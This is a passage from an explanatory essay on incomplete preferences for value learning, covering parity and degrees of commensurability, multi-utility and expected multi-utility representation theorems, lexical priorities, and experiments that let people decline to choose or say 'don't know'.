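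The account also allows for vagueness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and adds vagueness to his model by letting it be unclear exactly which orderings are permissible. In the job example, the ends of the range of weights would be vague. Some versions of A would then be borderline cases of parity, but the original A and B would be on a par wherever we drew the ends, as long as the range extended to both sides of 0.5.

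### How close is an option to being better?

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, argue that incommensurability comes in degrees. In their example, Einstein and Bach seem impossible to rank as geniuses, but placing Einstein above Chopin is a little easier, above Schumann easier still, and above Salieri not hard at all. Their simplest measure is the share of permissible orderings that rank x above y. If the share is close to 1 but below it, x is "almost better" than y.

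If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 counts equally, A ranks above B in 50% of the range and A+ does in 65% of it. A version of A with an income score of 9.9 would rank above B in 98% of the range, so it would be almost better than B. This provides the steady gradation Broome asked for without any vagueness, which removes much of the advantage he claimed for his own view.

The percentages depend on how we measure the range. If we describe the same range by the exchange rate w/(1 − w), which runs from about 0.67 to 1.5, and count every exchange rate equally, A's share against B rises from 50% to 60%. The range allows three strict orderings of A, A+ and B, since A+ always beats A and B can come first, second or last. If we count each ordering once, A's share against B falls to a third. Hájek and Rabinowicz let some orderings count for more than others, choosing the weights to fit the value judgements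 we already accept, and they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. A learner could safely report that A+ comes closer than A to beating B, because every ordering that puts A above B also puts A+ above B. It should not report "50%" as a fact about the person, and certainly not as the probability that A is better, since on this account A is definitely not better.

A learner also cannot treat "almost better" as if it meant "better". Suppose the permissible orderings of four options, from best to worst, are 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 and 1-4-3-2. Option 2 ranks above option 1 in two of the three orderings, 3 ranks above 2 in two, and 4 ranks above 3 in two, but 1 ranks above 4 in all three. With 101 options, the same construction ranks each option above the one before it in 99% of orderings, while the first option still ranks above the last in all of them.

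Hájek and Rabinowicz designed this proposal for a problem in population ethics. In Derek Parfit's example, each population in a series is much larger than the one before, with slightly worse lives, and the last is an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Every step looks like an improvement, but Parfit found it repugnant to conclude that the last population is better than the first. If some steps are only almost improvements, that conclusion does not follow. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it avoids the repugnant conclusion only with serious drawbacks. Their objection is about populations, so the warning about long chains of near-certain comparisons holds even if they are right.

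### What should the learner record?

The four accounts require different outputs, even given the same facts in the job example. In the percentages below, every weight in the range counts equally.

| Account | A and B | A+ and B | Format of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No entry | No entry | A ranking with missing entries |
| Parity | "On a par" | "On a par" | A ranking with a fourth label |
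| Vagueness | "A is better" is 50% true | "A+ is better" is 65% true | A degree of truth for each comparison |
| Permissible rankings | Some put A first, others B | Some put A+ first, others B | A set of rankings |

Supervaluationism needs only "definitely true", "definitely false" and "indeterminate". Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that a supporter of the vagueness view could add degrees of truth by measuring the share of sharpenings on which a sentence is true.

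Replacing the missing entry for A and B with a fourth label, "on a par", adds nothing to the ranking. The label is useful when a learner also encounters incomparable pairs, because it distinguishes the two kinds of pair. It may also affect what the learner does next. Chang believes that a justified choice requires comparable options, so on her view a person can justifiably choose between jobs that are on a par, perhaps by committing to one, but not between incomparable jobs.

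The vagueness and permissible-rankings accounts can use the same data structure, a set of scoring functions with one for each weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Both treat A+ as better than A, because every function scores it higher. If only some functions score A above B, a learner built on the vagueness view should answer that it is indeterminate whether A is better than B, while one built on Rabinowicz's view should answer that A is not better. Chang thinks people's judgements favour the second answer. She says that in hard cases we are inclined to judge that neither option is better, whereas we are as willing to call Herbert "bald" as "not bald". A questionnaire could test this by offering "neither is better" and "it is unclear which is better" as separate answers.

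A set of rankings usually holds more information than the other formats. We can work out the missing entries by checking where the rankings disagree, and we can add parity labels or percentages afterwards, but we can't always recover the rankings from the other formats. For example, if the only permissible weights were 0.4 and 0.6, the four jobs would have the same missing entries as they do with the whole range. But B would rank either above both A and A+ or below both, so the small raise would not change which job ranks higher under any permissible ranking. With the whole range, a weight of 0.48 puts B between A and A+, so the raise does make a difference.

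A set of utility functions cannot represent extreme incomparability, in which no permissible ordering ranks the pair, because each function ranks every pair. It can express only seven of Rabinowicz's fifteen relations, those in which every permissible ordering ranks the pair. Hájek and Rabinowicz think that extreme incomparability clearly holds between things of different kinds, such as a person and a state of affairs, but that it is less clear whether it ever holds between things of the same kind. If it does hold between two careers, a learner that outputs utility functions would need a separate way to record it.

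## How does a set of utility functions represent a partial ranking?

A single utility function ranks every pair of options. A set of functions can leave gaps, provided we count only the comparisons on which all of them agree. Economists call a set U a multi-utility representation of a ranking when, for every pair of options,

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The job example uses a set of utility functions, one for each weight on income from 0.4 to 0.6. Two options are equally good when every function gives them the same score. Option x is strictly better than y when every function scores x at least as high as y and at least one scores x higher. If one function scores x higher and another scores y higher, as happens with jobs A and B, the two are unranked.

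Any set of functions produces a preorder in this way, because "at least as large as" is reflexive and transitive for numbers. Whether every preorder comes from some set of functions depends on whether the options include lotteries.

### Options without lotteries

If we only want to rank sure options, a suitable set of utility functions always exists. *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015) credits this result to *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011). To prove it, for each option z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x ≽ z whenever y ≽ z, so no function scores y above x. If x is not at least as good as y, then u_y scores y above x, because it gives y a 1 and x a 0.

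For the four jobs, the functions are:

| Job | u_A | u_B | u_A+ | u_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A+ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A+ scores at least as high as A in every column. This holds for no other pair of jobs, so the set of utility functions ranks A+ above A and leaves every other pair unranked, just as the partial ranking does.

These functions are of little use to a value learner, though, because they restate the ranking one option at a time and don't help rank a fifth job. The weighted scores, in contrast, apply to any job with a known income and amount of free time. Economists therefore usually ask for better-behaved functions, such as continuous ones. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, proved results of this kind for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok later found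 that the requirements for such functions are surprisingly weak unless the set has to be finite.

### How many functions does a ranking need?

In 1941 Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller defined the dimension of a partial ranking as the smallest number of complete rankings whose shared comparisons are exactly those of the partial ranking. The definition treats equally good options as one. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *On a geometrical notion of dimension for partially ordered sets*, point out that when there are finitely or countably many options, this is also the smallest number of utility functions that can represent the ranking. Candeal, in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, uses the same idea to characterise the rankings that finitely many utility functions can represent.

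The partial ranking of the four jobs has dimension two. A weight of 0.4 gives the order B, D, A+, A, and a weight of 0.6 gives A+, A, D, B. Only A+ and A keep the same relative order under both weights, so the two utility functions together reproduce the whole partial ranking. A single utility function could not, because it would compare every pair of jobs, and the partial ranking leaves some pairs unranked.

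Some small rankings need three utility functions. Suppose six jobs have the same pay and differ only in three perks: a pension, childcare and working from home. Three jobs each offer a different perk, and the other three each offer a different pair of perks. The person thinks that adding a perk makes a job better, but has no view about how the perks compare. The pension-only job is worse than either job that combines the pension with another perk, but it is unranked against the job with childcare and working from home.

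To keep that gap, some function must score the pension-only job above the job with childcare and home working. Adding a perk can't lower a job's score, so the same function must put childcare alone below the pension with home working, and home working alone below the pension with childcare. Those pairs are gaps too, so each needs a further function that reverses the order. Three functions are enough if each gives three points for a different perk and one point for each of the others.

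The same construction with n perks needs n functions. A computer can quickly check whether two functions are enough for a finite ranking, but for any larger fixed number the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Someone with exact exchange rates between the three perks cares about the same three things but needs only one function, so the dimension isn't a count of the person's values.

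### The expected multi-utility theorem

A ranking of sure options does not determine how to rank gambles. Suppose a coin flip between jobs A and B is compared with the compromise job D. At a weight of 0.4, the flip has an expected score of 5.4, against 5.25 for D, and at 0.6 it has 5.6 against 5.5. The flip is therefore better than D at every weight in the range, although neither A nor B is better than D. The table of zeros and ones gives the same ranking of the jobs but leaves the flip and D unranked, because D scores higher under u_D and the flip scores higher under u_A.

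Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised that a theory of gambles without completeness was possible. They wrote that it would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they called "more complicated and less satisfactory". Aumann remarked in 1962 that the details had never appeared and that it was not clear to him how the approach would work. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) supplied the details.

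Their theorem concerns lotteries over a set X of prizes, which must be a compact metric space. Any finite list of prizes qualifies, and so does every amount of money from 0 to 1, including both ends. The preferences must satisfy three conditions:

- Preorder: the relation ≽ is reflexive and transitive.
- Independence: if p ≽ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r for every lottery r and every λ strictly between 0 and 1.
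- Continuity: if pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and these lotteries converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

The theorem states that preferences meet these three conditions exactly when some closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions represents them through expected values:

p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] − E_q[u] ≥ 0 for each function u in U.

Here p and q are any two lotteries, and E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. Convexity means that if U contains two functions, it also contains every weighted average of them.

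This continuity condition has to differ from the one in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Two functions represent the traveller who can't compare Bangkok with a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam when the chance of Cardiff is between 0.6 and 0.8. Both give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, but one gives Bangkok 0.6 and the other gives it 0.8. No gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok, so the older axiom fails even though nothing about these preferences seems unreasonable. *A representation of partially ordered preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives an extreme version, with functions that put the middle prize anywhere strictly between 0 and 1. The three prizes are still in order, but no gamble between the best and the worst can be ranked against the middle one.

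Investors use a partial ranking of the same type, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose we know only that someone prefers more money to less. U then contains every increasing function of money. An even chance of £50 or £100 ranks above a sure £40 because it has higher expected utility under every function in U. An even chance of nothing or £100 does not, because a function that represents enough risk aversion gives the £40 higher expected utility.

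### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses differences between lotteries. A lottery over the four jobs is a list of four probabilities, so subtracting one lottery from another gives four numbers that sum to zero. Swapping a sure A for a sure A+, for example, moves a probability of 1 from A to A+.

Only these differences matter to the ranking. Suppose that r ≽ s, and that p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive λ. Rearranging the equation gives

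p/(1 + λ) + λs/(1 + λ) = q/(1 + λ) + λr/(1 + λ).

By independence, the right-hand side is at least as good as the same mixture with s in place of r. So p mixed with s is at least as good as q mixed with s in the same proportions. Under the axioms, we can cancel the shared s, which leaves p ≽ q. Dubra and colleagues take this cancellation step from an unpublished paper by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells.

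Let C be the set of all favourable differences and their positive multiples. C is a cone because multiplying a favourable difference by a positive number leaves it favourable. It is also convex because the sum of two favourable differences is favourable. The continuity axiom makes C closed, meaning it includes its boundary.

The closed convex cone C is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it. Each half-space corresponds to a utility function u and contains the changes that do not lower the expected value of u. If p is not at least as good as q, then p − q lies outside C, and by the separating hyperplane theorem some hyperplane has C on one side and p − q on the other. The hyperplane's coefficients give a utility function that respects every comparison the person makes but scores p below q. Therefore p is at least as good as q exactly when every utility function that respects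 the person's comparisons scores p at least as high as q, and the two are unranked when these functions disagree about which is better.

We can draw this cone for the jobs, because their scores depend only on expected income and expected free time. A change of i points in income and f points in free time is favourable when

0.4i + 0.6f ≥ 0 and 0.6i + 0.4f ≥ 0.

Each condition describes half of the plane, and the two halves overlap in a wedge. An extra point of income makes up for losing at most two-thirds of a point of free time, and a job that pays one point less must offer at least one and a half points more free time. The move from B to A, (4, −4), lies outside the wedge, as does the reverse move. The move from D to the coin flip, (0, 0.25), lies inside it because the flip has the same expected income as D and slightly more free time.

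If the person could rank every pair of lotteries, C would contain each difference or its opposite. The wedge would then widen to a half-plane (or the whole plane, if the person were indifferent between everything), and one utility function would be enough, as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern case.

The geometry is also convenient for computation. Each known preference p ≽ q adds one linear inequality, which excludes the functions that score p below q. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that when finitely many preferences determine the whole ranking, the remaining functions form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) finds a similar structure for finite sets of options without assuming lotteries, and notes that linear programming can handle it.

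### What the ranking reveals about the set

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences, and Dubra and colleagues state exactly when they do. Let ⟨U⟩ be the set of all functions we can build from a set U by multiplying its functions by non-negative numbers, adding them together, adding constants and taking limits. Two sets U and V represent the same preferences over lotteries if and only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩. If U contains a single function u, ⟨U⟩ contains only functions of the form a·u + b with a ≥ 0, which is the usual result for complete preferences.

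The functions we build from U don't change the ranking, because if every function in U ranks p above q, their sums do too. The two functions at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 can therefore represent the whole interval. The function at w = 0.45, for example, is three-quarters of the first plus one-quarter of the second. No permitted combination produces the function at w = 0.39, and adding it to the set can change the ranking. Job B ties at 0.4 with a job that scores 7 for income and 5 for free time, and trails it by a full point at 0.6, so the other job is better. At 0.39, B comes out slightly ahead, so adding that function would leave the two jobs unranked.

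Preferences over lotteries therefore determine the ends of the range, 0.4 and 0.6, but cannot show whether the person regards the weights between them as permissible too. To find out, a learner would need other evidence, such as what the person says about people who weigh income differently.

The preferences also don't fix the scale of one function relative to another. A leads B by 0.8 at one end of the range and trails by 0.8 at the other, so averaging the two functions gives a tie. But we can triple every score in the w = 0.6 function without changing how it ranks any two jobs. The average then ranks jobs as a weight of 0.55 would, not 0.5, and A comes out ahead of B. A designer who averages the set to get a single answer is choosing a trade-off that isn't in the person's preferences.

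### Aumann's single function

In 1962, Aumann looked for a weaker representation, a single function u whose expected value is higher for p than for q whenever p is strictly better, and equal whenever the two are equally good. The function at w = 0.5 meets these conditions for the jobs. It gives A+ a score of 5.75, A and B 5.5, and D 5.375, so A+ scores higher than A, which matches the person's preference.

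It also ties A with B and puts both above D, although the person does not rank those pairs. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which comparisons came from the person. Dubra and colleagues make this objection to Aumann's approach, and it applies equally to a reward model.

Such a function does not exist for every partial ranking. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one theorem in his original paper was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Dubra and colleagues show that their axioms are strong enough to guarantee such a function. They take a suitable list of functions from U, scale each one down so that the total stays finite, and add them up. In the jobs example, adding the functions at the two ends gives the ranking at w = 0.5.

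Aumann's function does have one advantage over an arbitrary member of U, which is that any option that maximises it is maximal, meaning that nothing else on the menu beats it. Alcantud and colleagues point out that maximising a single member of U does not guarantee this. For example, the function at w = 0.4 ties B with the better job at (7, 5), so a system using that function alone might choose B. Evren (2014), in *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations*, observes that the 2004 theorem typically delivers some functions with this defect.

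For the jobs, we can avoid the defect by using every weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The ranking stays the same, and every function now respects every strict preference, but the set is infinite. Alcantud and colleagues prove that on a connected space, no finite set of continuous functions can both respect all strict preferences and represent a ranking with gaps, unless the ranking has no strict preferences at all. The lotteries over a list of jobs form a connected space, so the result applies here. A designer who stores only the functions for weights 0.4 and 0.6 therefore has to compare options using both. How an agent should choose when they disagree is a separate problem.

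### Unsettled tastes and unsettled beliefs

So far, the gaps in the ranking have come from unsettled tastes, with the probabilities known. In Truman Bewley's 1986 model, they come from unsettled probabilities instead. The person has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and prefers one act to another when the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

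Suppose a person values a start-up job at 10 if the company survives and 4 if it fails, and a secure job at 7. If the person can say only that the chance of survival is between 0.4 and 0.6, the start-up job's expected value lies anywhere from 6.4 to 7.6, so the two jobs are unranked. The mathematics is nearly the same as before, and Nau describes the roles of probabilities and utilities as reversed.

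The difference matters to a value learner because evidence about the company could let the person compare the start-up with the secure job, but it would not help them compare A and B, whose income and free time they already know. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the two sources "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes", and characterise the second by the axioms it satisfies. A value learner can try to separate them by offering gambles with known odds. If the person can compare the secure job with a coin flip between outcomes worth 10 and 4, but not with the start-up, the indecisiveness is in their beliefs.

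When both probabilities and utilities are unsettled, one approach keeps a separate set of each and allows any probability distribution to be paired with any utility function. Nau notes that this arises naturally when people assess the two independently, but that it lacks a compelling basis in axioms. The more general approach keeps a set of specific pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function.

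Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two people who differ in both their beliefs and their utilities but rank at least two prizes in the same order. They show that the only probability-utility pairs that respect every strict preference the two people share are the two people's own.

Averaging two people's beliefs and utilities can reverse a preference they share. Suppose the best job has a utility of 1, the worst has 0, and a part-time post is in between. Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will shrink and values the part-time post at 0.8. Ben thinks the chance is 80% and values the post at 0.2. An offer of the part-time post if the company shrinks, and the worst job otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.16 for both of them. They would both prefer a lottery ticket with a known 20% chance of the best job, which is worth 0.2. Averaging their probabilities and utilities gives a 50%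 chance and a value of 0.5, so the offer is now worth 0.25 and ranks above the ticket.

The same problem arises for one person who is torn between Ann's view and Ben's. If only the person's tastes are unsettled, a learner can add the utility functions between two others without changing the ranking. But if it adds the pairs between Ann's and Ben's, it leaves unranked some options that the person had clearly ranked. The hyperplane argument behind the 2004 theorem does not directly apply because the set of pairs is not convex, so Seidenfeld and colleagues had to use much more elaborate methods.

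Nau recovers the simpler geometry by averaging expected utilities instead of averaging beliefs and tastes separately. For Ann and Ben, this keeps the offer at 0.16, but the result no longer splits neatly into a belief and a taste, because the part-time post has a utility of 0.32 if the company shrinks and 0.68 if it grows. To recover ordinary pairs of a belief and a taste, Nau needs a stronger axiom that makes the value of a prize independent of the circumstances. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni also developed representations with several probabilities and several utilities. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, notes that such representations can also help to explain some complete preferences.

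### Lexical priorities

Some preferences cannot be represented by any set of utility functions. Suppose someone puts safety first and considers pay only when two jobs are exactly equally safe. Let y be a warehouse job, let z be the same job with better pay, and let x be a safer job. This person prefers z to y, but they also prefer any gamble between x and y to z, as long as the chance of x is above zero, because the gamble is safer overall.

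If a set of functions represented these preferences, every u in the set would satisfy

αu(x) + (1 − α)u(y) ≥ u(z)

for every positive α. As α shrinks towards zero, the left-hand side approaches u(y), so u(y) ≥ u(z). Since this holds for every function, y would be at least as good as z, and the person would not mind losing the extra pay.

Such a person violates a condition called mixture continuity, which requires that if every mixture of x and y containing some x is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that this condition excludes lexicographic rankings, which compare options on one feature and use another only to break ties. Allowing gaps in the ranking does not avoid this problem, because the safety-first ranking has no gaps.

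Most of the difficulty here comes from lotteries. For a finite list of jobs with certain outcomes, one utility function can rank the jobs by safety and then rank equally safe jobs by pay. If safety and pay can each be any real number, the ranking still has a multi-utility representation, but Hack and colleagues point out that it needs uncountably many functions, even though the ranking is complete and so has dimension one.

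A very large weight on safety can often approximate a safety-first ranking. If expected pay runs from 0 to 10 and the learner never distinguishes risks that differ by less than one in a million, a weight above ten million on the chance of avoiding injury reproduces that ranking exactly. The ranking requires accepting even the largest pay cut for a one-in-a-million improvement in safety. Few people would endorse that, which suggests that many apparent lexical priorities are only strong preferences.

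If one good has absolute priority over another, the learner needs non-Archimedean utilities, in which no quantity of the lesser good adds up to the greater one. Herzberg's *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009) proves a representation theorem for such utilities and builds on Aumann's work to cover incomplete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI safety requires both incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities, so they would not regard a set of ordinary utility functions as enough.

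### Infinitely many outcomes

Mixture continuity is necessary for a set of utility functions to represent a partial ranking, but McCarthy and colleagues were surprised to find that it is not sufficient, even when independence also holds. The two conditions together are sufficient when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, where dimension is the number of independent directions in which a lottery can change. In every space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy both conditions but have no such representation.

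Mixture continuity requires the cone of favourable differences to be closed only along straight lines, meaning that it contains its endpoints along each line. This is enough for the proof when the space has finitely or countably many dimensions, because a hyperplane can then separate the convex cone from any point outside it. With uncountably many dimensions, a cone can be closed along every line and still have a point outside it that no hyperplane separates from it, so no utility function that agrees with the ranking rules out the comparison that point represents.

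This explains why Dubra and colleagues used a stronger continuity axiom. McCarthy and colleagues show that mixture continuity could not replace it when there are infinitely many prizes, but that the weaker axiom can be kept by adding a condition called countable domination. Roughly, this condition requires a countable list of improvements such that every other improvement is at most finitely many times larger than one on the list.

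Dubra and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for rankings of simple lotteries, which give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, when the outcomes can be any set. Leonetti shows that, with a matching continuity axiom, the theorem holds for every such ranking if the set of outcomes is finite or countable, but fails for some rankings if it is uncountable. A learner that describes outcomes by finite strings of text or digits can describe only countably many of them, so for such a learner lexical priorities limit the theorem's use in practice much more than the size of the outcome space does.

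### Are the functions in anyone's head?

A set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences without describing how the person thinks. The two functions at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 can represent someone who wavers between two outlooks, someone who considers every weight in between reasonable, or someone who has never thought about weights and cannot choose between A and B. All three could have the same preferences over lotteries.

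Economists have suggested several interpretations of the set. Dubra and colleagues mention a coalition whose members each have their own utility function. Leonetti describes a decision maker who is unsure about their future tastes. Alcantud and colleagues adopt Evren's idea that each function that respects all the strict preferences describes a "possible self". The theorem is compatible with each interpretation but does not support one over another.

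Even someone who thinks that A and B cannot be compared can therefore use this format. The set would represent the missing comparison as a disagreement between functions, and nobody would have to regard either function as a permissible ranking.

A learner can use the set of utility functions to report that A+ is better than A and that A and B are unranked. It would need more evidence to tell the person that part of them prefers B.

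## What is lost when people must choose and the learner fits one utility function?

A learner can use a set of utility functions to represent a gap in someone's preferences only if its data contain some sign of that gap. Most preference data come from forced choice, which allows neither "equal" nor "I cannot rank these" as an answer. Someone who cannot rank jobs A and B still has to click on one. Economists have run experiments in which people could decline to choose, and the results give some idea of how many such gaps are missing from forced-choice data.

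### Letting people say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, ran online experiments with over 1,300 people, 639 of them in the main sample. Participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb. One reference gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. Another paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. Each person compared both reference gambles with the same 25 gambles in two rounds. In the free round, they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. In the forced round, they had to rank one gamble higher.

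People need a reason to admit that they don't know. If the experimenter flips a coin whenever someone answers "don't know", some people will give that answer because they want the coin flip. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from the free round and use them to pick between two gambles in a question they would never face. The algorithm ignored every "don't know". This gave people a reason to state any preference they had and to say "don't know" rather than guess when they had none.

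In the October 2022 version of the paper, 39% of the main sample answered "don't know" at least once, but the sample as a whole gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons. Those who used it did so an average of 3.3 times in 50, and at most 17 times.

People treated "I don't know" as different from a tie. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and under 1% said they didn't know. Ties also tended to involve similar gambles, while gaps in preference involved gambles that were further apart. We would expect this if gaps come from trade-offs, because choosing between two distant gambles usually means giving up a lot of money in one outcome to gain a lot in the other.

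Another 200 people saw a version in which symbols hid some of the payments and others appeared as long sums with unknown terms. About half of the answers to the sums were "don't know", and 76% of people gave that answer at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that 39% is a lower bound and that more complicated choices would reveal more gaps. That may be true, but the 76% is weak evidence for it, because these participants didn't know what the gambles paid, and someone can have complete preferences about money without knowing that. The result does show that most people will say "don't know" when they have a good reason to.

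### What changes when the answer is no longer available

When participants had stated a strict preference between gambles in the free round, they reversed it in the forced round 14% of the time. Forced choices were also less coherent, with about 4.0% violating transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences in the free round. Counting violations that involve ties raises the free-round figure to 3.3%, so letting people decline to choose improves coherence, but perhaps only slightly.

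When people were forced to choose, 29% of transitivity violations involved a pair that the same person had called tied or unrankable in the free round, but so did 22% of transitive choices. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of the violations to ties and gaps in preferences, but most of that third would be expected even if ties and gaps did not cause violations.

They also suggest that a reversal may reveal a gap in preferences that the person is unaware of. If we count reversals as gaps, 98% of people have incomplete preferences. This figure is weak evidence of incompleteness, since anyone with a 14% chance of slipping on each of more than forty questions will almost certainly slip at least once. More interesting evidence is that questions on which more people answered "don't know" also tended to be those on which more people reversed themselves, with a correlation of at least 0.8.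 Slips that were equally likely on every question would not produce this pattern, although close calls between nearly equal gambles might.

### Unsettled tastes or unsettled beliefs?

A person might fail to rank two of these gambles because they don't know how likely a verb is, as in Bewley's model, or because their attitude to risk is unsettled.

The data suggest that the gaps came mostly from tastes, specifically unsettled attitudes to risk, rather than from uncertainty about probabilities. About 47% of participants said they were unsure of the probability they had given. Of these, 43% reported a gap at some point, but so did 36% of those who were sure. Among the unsure, people who gave a wider range of probabilities were no more likely to report gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti then repeated the experiment with about 300 new people, replacing the dictionary with a draw from a few cards so that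 everyone knew the chance was one-third or one-half. The share reporting a gap was 37%, almost the same as before.

However, someone whose tastes are unsettled may still have a preference. When participants who had used the "don't know" answer were asked afterwards why, 75% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and only 17% said they didn't know how to compare the two. Someone who has a ranking but hasn't worked it out could truthfully give the first reason. The experiment separates tastes from beliefs, but it doesn't show whether these participants lacked a preference or had one that was hard to identify.

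### Paying to postpone

Another method is to charge people for not choosing. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues recall a story in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't decide and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

Their laboratory version used five headsets with similar prices and different strengths. The only wireless one, for example, came from a less familiar brand. Participants saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each person made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one person in four received the headset they chose. Postponing cost these winners £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second,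 and switching from an earlier choice cost them £4 or £6.

Nielsen and Rigotti found that about 35% of people used the option to postpone. The group that could postpone was generally more consistent when it did choose. Most of the people who postponed were best described by a model in which someone with transitive but incomplete preferences chooses an option when it beats all the others and postpones when none does. Ordinary utility maximisation fitted their behaviour less well. The group that had to choose became more consistent as the session went on, which suggests that some people were discovering their preferences by thinking about the headsets.

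People may postpone a choice for reasons other than incomplete preferences. In the first experiment they could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they may have been paying for information. Amartya Sen called gaps in preference that come from missing information "tentative", and those that come from an unresolved conflict of values "assertive". In the second experiment people could not try on the headsets, but someone might still pay 50p to put off a tiresome decision. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that postponement alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

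An earlier experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, in a 2006 working paper, has a similar weakness. Participants chose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and could postpone the choice to a later session. They postponed even when it cost them a little, which Danan and Ziegelmeyer called "true indecisiveness". Cettolin and Riedl point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015) that this interpretation depends on an assumed link between lacking a preference and wanting flexibility. A person with a definite preference today may pay to wait if they expect to feel differently next week.

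### Ties and coin flips

Cettolin and Riedl avoided delay altogether. Their participants made 21 choices between two urns, both holding 100 balls, each red or black, and could win €15 by drawing a colour they had picked in advance. Urn B's mixture was unknown and never changed, while urn A's was known and went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. For each choice, people could also say they were indifferent and let a fair random device decide.

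This is the small-improvement test with balls in place of salary. If someone is indifferent when urn A has 45 winning balls, they should prefer urn A when it has 50. Someone with a single value for urn B can therefore be indifferent at most once, unless they ignore differences of five balls. About half of the participants asked for the random device more than once. In another experiment, a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, and hardly anyone asked for the device more than once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

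That leaves the possibility that people like to randomise. A person with complete preferences may want to hedge by splitting a bet between a known and an unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate the two explanations. It tested whether participants would give up some money for the coin flip, as a person who values it should and a person who merely has no preference should not. Among the people with the puzzling pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, about a third seemed to like randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions. So only about a quarter of all participants gave clear evidence of incomplete preferences.

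In another study, people often chose to randomise. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let people mix a gamble with a sure amount. When the gamble was an even chance of $20 or nothing, people typically mixed it with every sure amount from $5.30 to $11.90. Cettolin and Riedl also used known odds when they offered sure payments, but they saw almost no repeated requests for the random device. The two studies used different response formats, and the contrast is a reason not to treat any one measured rate as a fact about human preferences.

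Forced choice hides indifference, among other things. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people select several items from each of 50 menus of gift cards. He counted 100 of them as approximate utility maximisers, and for 83% of these, the best-fitting rankings contained at least one tie. But the test was lenient, since he could discard up to 15 of a person's 50 choices. Participants also had no way to say that they couldn't rank two cards, and someone who couldn't might well have selected both.

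*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) carefully separates ties, hedging and gaps in preferences. People bet on which of two shapes was larger. They could mix the two bets, and for each bet they could state a range of winning probabilities that they found hard to rank against it. Someone who gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets and then mixes them equally violates even very general models in which preferences are complete and people like to hedge. Many choices fitted ordinary expected utility. Many of the rest didn't fit these general models either.

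Everyone in that experiment wanted the larger shape, so the gaps came from beliefs about the shapes. The urns also tested beliefs. Unsettled tastes matter more for a value learner, and the evidence on them depends heavily on Nielsen and Rigotti. Halevy and colleagues criticise that study's method because participants had no strict incentive to answer truthfully and could not teach the algorithm that they wanted a coin flip. However, two very different algorithms produced similar answers, and under 1% of the people who never said "don't know" gave distrust of the algorithm as their reason. Some people probably have gaps in their tastes even about small sums of money, but the exact share is uncertain.

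### Could it all be noise?

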